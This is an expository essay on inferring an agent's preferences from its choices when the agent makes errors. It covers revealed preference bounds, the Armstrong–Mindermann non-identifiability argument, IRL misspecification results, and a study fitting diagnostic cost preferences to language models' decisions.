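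The index leaves the utility function open, and Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible". A model that puts a retiree's entire savings into the same asset at any price has an index of 1, and so does one that keeps all the money when asked to share it. The penalty would not discourage either. It could even encourage a model to spend half of every budget on each good, since that rule guarantees a perfect score without weighing the options. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only as a supplement to training signals about what the model should prefer.

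## Separating preferences from mistakes

A model that puts a retiree's savings into the same asset at every price may be acting on its preferences, or it may be mistakenly ignoring prices. Both explanations fit the same choices. To explain an agent's behaviour, an observer needs both a utility function and an account of the agent's errors, and can often change one and still fit the data by adjusting the other.

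### Every utility function fits if errors can be large enough

In the quasilinear model, any utility function $u$ for which $V(p^t)$ is finite at every observed price vector is consistent with the data if the consumer's optimisation errors are $V(p^t) + p^t \cdot x^t - u(x^t)$. These errors depend only on $u$ and the data, so each utility function has its own list of them. The data can therefore contradict such a function only in combination with a limit on the errors.

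Any bounded utility function fits the data if the limit $\varepsilon$ is high enough. Suppose $u$ lies between $a$ and $b$ on all the bundles the agent could have chosen. Prices aren't negative, so $V(p^t)$ is at most $b$, and the gap at observation $t$ is at most $b - a + p^t \cdot x^t$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the largest of these bounds, then $u$ $\varepsilon$-rationalises the data. Similarly, in the budget model, every increasing utility function fits once we shrink the budgets far enough.

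In data set C, the agent bought 1 unit at a price of 3, then 3 units at 2, then 2 units at 1. The table shows how much error each explanation of these purchases requires.

| Explanation | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| The fitted function $\min\{3x,\ 2x + 1.5,\ x + 4\}$ | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 units are all equally valuable, and other quantities are worthless | 4 |
| The good is worthless in any quantity | 6 |
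| The negative of the fitted function, so that the agent dislikes the good | 13 |

Nobody would believe the last explanation, because an error of 13 on a purchase of 6 seems absurd, but that judgement is not in the data.

Any explanation of the choices must allow for an error of at least 0.5, but the agent's actual error could be larger, as it was for the agent that overestimated every price. An observer who uses the minimal error, $\varepsilon^*$, as the limit is assuming that the actual error is no larger.

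### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a more general argument about inverse reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, an observer infers what an agent wants from a series of actions, each of which can affect the situations the agent faces later. A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's action in every situation, and a reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation. The paper adds a planner $f$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer wants to find the pair $(f, R)$ that produced the behaviour, so that $f(R) = \pi$.

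"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, so collecting more data can't help. Even then, every reward function $R$ is compatible with the behaviour, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always return $\pi$. The proof is trivial, as the paper acknowledges, but the consequences are serious for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The paper cites a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

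The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that three useless pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
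- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

A program that specifies the simplest pair producing the policy needs only a few more lines to compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function, and a few more to turn the policy into any of the useless pairs. The useless pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does is the counterpart of the utility function that assigns 1 to every purchased bundle and 0 to the rest, and is just as uninformative.

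Choosing the simplest explanation can't even determine whether the agent likes or dislikes something. For any planner $f$, define the planner $-f$ by $(-f)(R) = f(-R)$. Then $(-f)(-R) = f(R) = \pi$, so a competent agent that wants $R$ behaves exactly like an agent that wants $-R$ and always acts against its own preferences. The two descriptions are almost the same length because they differ by little more than a couple of minus signs.

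Boltzmann rationality, the standard statistical model of imperfect choice, has the same symmetry. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$, where $U$ is the choice's expected utility (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). As $\beta$ rises from zero to infinity, choices go from random to optimal. Only the product $\beta U$ affects the probabilities, so changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves them the same. Researchers reasonably assume that $\beta$ is positive, but no choice data could confirm this.

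Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones, because a realistic planner would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is not a reliable guide, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

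"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. The paper argues that people share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

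### What a known bound rules out

The quasilinear model makes two such assumptions: the agent would rather keep its money than lose it, and its choices come within $\varepsilon$ of the best net utility. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, these assumptions rule out the strange explanations of data set C. The agent paid 6 for 3 units when it could have bought 1 unit for 2, so if its error was below 4, it must value 3 units more than 1 unit.

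Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early machine-learning counterpart of the minimal error $\varepsilon^*$. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues searched for reward functions under which the observed behaviour fell only slightly short of the best alternative. As with $\varepsilon^*$, the search makes sense only if we assume the agent was trying to do well.

Knowing a bound on the agent's error still leaves a range of possible utility functions, and observing more purchases may not remove it. Suppose the agent is perfectly rational with utility $u$, but the observer knows only that its error is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $w$ be any function that differs from $u$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ at every bundle. Replacing $u$ with $w$ raises the best net utility by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and lowers the net utility of the chosen bundle by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Under $w$, the chosen bundle is therefore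 within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every observation, so the observer cannot rule out $w$, however many observations there are. The inferred difference in value between two bundles can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon$ in either direction. If $\varepsilon$ is one dollar, we can learn that the agent values one holiday at 500 dollars more than another, but not which of two similar sandwiches it prefers.

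A bound on how far the choices fall short of optimal is the kind of premise Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so it doesn't refute their argument. It also limits the error of an observer who knows it, because the observer can be badly wrong only where the utility functions consistent with the bound and the observed choices differ widely.

### Where a bound could come from

An agent that compares prices carelessly should take more care when it could lose more. An observer can test this by making the price differences larger. If the agent's error is at most $\varepsilon$ and it values A at $d$ more than B, it will always choose A when A's extra cost is below $d - \varepsilon$ and never when it is above $d + \varepsilon$. But higher stakes don't remove some errors, such as a habit of misreading prices by a fixed percentage.

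If an agent with stable tastes is repeatedly offered A and B at the same prices and doesn't always choose the same one, it must be making mistakes, unless the two options are tied. The range of extra costs over which its choices vary can be at most $2\varepsilon$ wide, so half the observed width is a lower limit on the largest error. It isn't an upper limit, because a steady bias moves the point where the agent switches from A to B without making its choices vary.

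Asking the agent what it thought the price of a good was, or why it bought the good, can reveal a bias that isn't apparent from its purchases, but the answers also need an error model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

Knowing an agent's limits can help narrow down the errors it is likely to make. For instance, an agent can't react to a price it never saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and computing power. They prefer this to a long list of known biases, which could leave out important ones. Armstrong and Mindermann object that a similar approach seems extremely difficult in practice. Explaining biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as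 evolution's, which they reject.

None of these sources is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses, so they give better evidence together. If an agent still switches at the same price after seeing a clear price label, with a lot of money at stake, that is much better evidence of its preferences than its purchases alone.

### Choices also depend on beliefs

An agent can also choose badly because it is wrong about what it is choosing. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this objection to revealed preference theory with Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, although life with Juliet was available. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1993 that beliefs can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation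 to tea but decline if the acquaintance had offered either tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the guest believes about the host.

A doctor's decision shows how preferences and beliefs can substitute for each other. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is ill with probability $q$. Missing an illness costs $c_{FN}$, and diagnosing a healthy patient costs $c_{FP}$. The doctor diagnoses an illness when

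$$q\,c_{FN} \ >\ (1 - q)\,c_{FP}.$$

A doctor who thinks illness and health are equally likely will diagnose illness if they consider a missed illness even slightly worse than a false alarm. A doctor who puts the probability of illness at 10 percent will diagnose it only if they consider a missed illness more than nine times as bad. An observer who sees only the diagnosis can't tell whether the doctor thought illness was likely or was especially worried about missing it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to the agent's whole model of the world, which behaviour also determines only in part. Its aim is to work out which actions the agent might still take in a new situation, given that uncertainty.

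An agent can also appear to make a mistake because the observer lacks information that the agent had. If a nurse noticed something that the hospital's records leave out, a good treatment decision may look like a bad one. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Their method resembles the search for a minimal error by the agent, except that it attributes the error to the record.

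In their 2009 paper *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that welfare economics rank options directly from choices, without explaining those choices by preferences and beliefs. They rank $x$ above $y$ if the agent never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, in any of the choices the analyst counts. The analyst can exclude a choice if there is evidence that the agent misunderstood its options.

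In data set A, the agent once chose (1, 2) when it could have had (2, 1), and once did the reverse, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither bundle above the other. If we learn that the agent misread the prices in the second observation, we can drop that choice, and the rule then ranks (1, 2) above (2, 1). Bernheim and Rangel's approach doesn't require a theory of the agent's mind, but the ranking is often incomplete. The analyst also needs evidence other than the choices themselves to decide which ones to exclude, just as an observer does to limit $\varepsilon$.

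### Sensitivity to a wrong model of the agent

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether the inferred reward function must be close to the true one when the observer's model of how the agent errs is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. A nontrivial reward function and its negative are at distance 1.

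For every continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can produce an error close to 1 in the inferred utility function. This happens when the agent is almost indifferent between two policies. An agent with a tiny preference for one chooses almost the same way as an agent with a tiny preference for the other, so a slight misreading of its behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking.

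This result is less alarming if we measure utility in money. Skalse and Abate's measure rescales every reward function to the same size, so reversing a preference worth a cent counts as much as reversing one worth a thousand dollars. In the quasilinear model, mistaking a one-cent preference for its opposite changes the estimated difference in utility by two cents. Skalse and Abate note that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees might be possible with other measures.

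Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Most models assume that the agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ receives a reward of 990 when it enters a room and a reward of −1,000 when it leaves one step later. At entry, the later reward is worth −990, so the two cancel and don't affect the agent's behaviour. But to an observer who discounts at 0.98, the later reward is worth only −980, so each visit appears to gain 10. The observer can't tell from behaviour whether such rewards exist, and they can be arbitrarily large. An observer with even a slightly wrong discount factor therefore has no guarantee of an error below 0.5, which corresponds to nearly unrelated reward functions. The same holds for an observer who is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

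A wrong value of $\beta$, by contrast, does not affect the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the inferred reward. In the quasilinear model the scale matters, and the observer got it wrong because the agent overestimated prices.

These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions, and they don't show that typical errors are large. Restricting the reward functions, for example by ruling out huge payments that cancel, might avoid some of these worst cases, but the observer would have to be sure that the true function met the restriction. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer study by the same researchers, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

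*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert that acts on the same slightly wrong reward function in every environment. The learned reward then performs about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual statistical error, so the observer inherits the expert's mistakes without magnifying them. This guarantee does not hold if the expert's behaviour fits no reward function close to the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method still returns a well-defined reward in that case, but not necessarily the expert's own.

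Varied environments help, much as varied prices do. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward can be used in new environments even though the data don't fully determine it. This doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because they allow the planner to be irrational in every environment. Most methods also assume that the agent behaves the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the rewards of an agent that is still learning, whose early mistakes are weak evidence of what it wants.

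### Revealed preference methods for machines

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adapt to what they detect. An observer flies a drone through a series of manoeuvres and records the radar's response to each. The observer then runs Afriat's test, treating the manoeuvres as prices and the responses as bundles, and if the radar passes, constructs the set of utility functions that fit. Krishnamurthy argues that the whole set lets the observer predict a range of future responses, while a single best estimate isn't useful because utility is ordinal.

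Classical inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is optimal and that the observer is passive. Krishnamurthy's method instead tests whether a radar's choices are optimal, and the observer chooses the probes. The basic test makes no allowance for error in the radar's optimisation or in the observer's measurements of its responses. A statistical version allows for noise in the measurements but still requires the radar to optimise exactly. Krishnamurthy also considers how a radar could hide its utility function by deliberately acting "dumb". An observer who treated such choices as mistakes would misjudge both the radar's preferences and its competence.

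Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, fits a utility function to consumer purchases with an algorithm called PEARL. The user chooses a form for the utility function, either a formula or a neural network built to be increasing and concave. PEARL then repeats two steps:

1. For each observation, find the cheapest bundle that is at least as good as the purchased one under the current utility function.
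2. Adjust the function to reduce the total difference between these minimum costs and what the agent spent.

PEARL minimises total overspending. This rules out a constant utility function, because the agent would have been equally well off spending nothing, and all its spending would count as error. If the data violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), PEARL first multiplies every bundle by the cost-efficiency index.

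Grześkiewicz tested PEARL on simulated consumers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted quantities for PEARL and for the best of seven standard prediction methods.

| Simulated data | Best standard method | PEARL, neural network | PEARL, correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact choices, 2 goods | 1.984 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Exact choices, 5 goods | 0.291 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
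| Random errors, 2 goods | 1.857 | 0.238 | 1.679 |
| Random errors, 5 goods | 2.107 | 0.830 | 2.664 |
| Tastes that vary with prices, 2 goods | 3.234 | 2.197 | 2.018 |
| Tastes that vary with prices, 5 goods | 3.846 | 3.065 | 4.530 |

The neural network version beat the standard methods in every comparison. The version with the correct formula lost both noisy comparisons with five goods, so knowing the form of the utility function didn't guarantee good predictions once the choices contained errors. PEARL assumes that preferences never change and treats every departure from the fitted function as a temporary shock, so it counts a change in tastes, as in the last two rows, as a mistake.

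### Estimating the preferences of language models

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with the beliefs problem by asking for beliefs separately. They gave language models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. With probability $q$ of illness, the expected costs of these options are $(1 - q)c_{FP}$, $q\,c_{FN}$ and $c_{\text{defer}}$. They then found the costs that made the model's decisions most likely, assuming it chooses each option with probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{expected cost})$.

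This is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta$ set to 1. Unlike a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, it allows errors of any size but makes large ones rare. If one option has an expected loss 2 units higher than the only alternative, the model gives it a 12 percent chance of being chosen. The data determine only ratios of losses, such as how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best option given its stated probabilities, first using the costs it reported when asked, then using costs fitted to its decisions. For the last column, the researchers added the true probability of illness to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

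| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

Fitted costs have an automatic advantage over the models' own accounts, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Even so, the models' accounts predicted their behaviour poorly, so they are a weak basis for an error bound here. Some of the fitted scores also reveal little about how the models weigh the two kinds of diagnostic error, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero is enough to explain that.

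Because the method relies on the stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues tested how errors in them would affect the results. Random changes of about 10 percent moved the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. This suggests that random noise has little effect, but a model that always acted on a higher probability than it reported would still appear to put more weight on avoiding missed illnesses than it did. The researchers also asked for the probabilities in prompts that specified the costs of errors and obtained similar estimates, so it is less likely that the framing of the question biased the results.

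The researchers then tried to change the models' preferences by stating the costs in the prompt. The fitted costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. The costs fitted after the change predicted how much decisions improved, with a correlation of 0.91.

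Supplying the true probability for a patient should have changed only the models' beliefs, but it also changed the preferences that the method recovered. When the researchers combined the original costs with the new probabilities to predict how much the decisions would improve, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they refitted the costs, and the new costs implied that the models had become less willing to defer. Within a single prompt, a fixed set of costs described most decisions fairly well.
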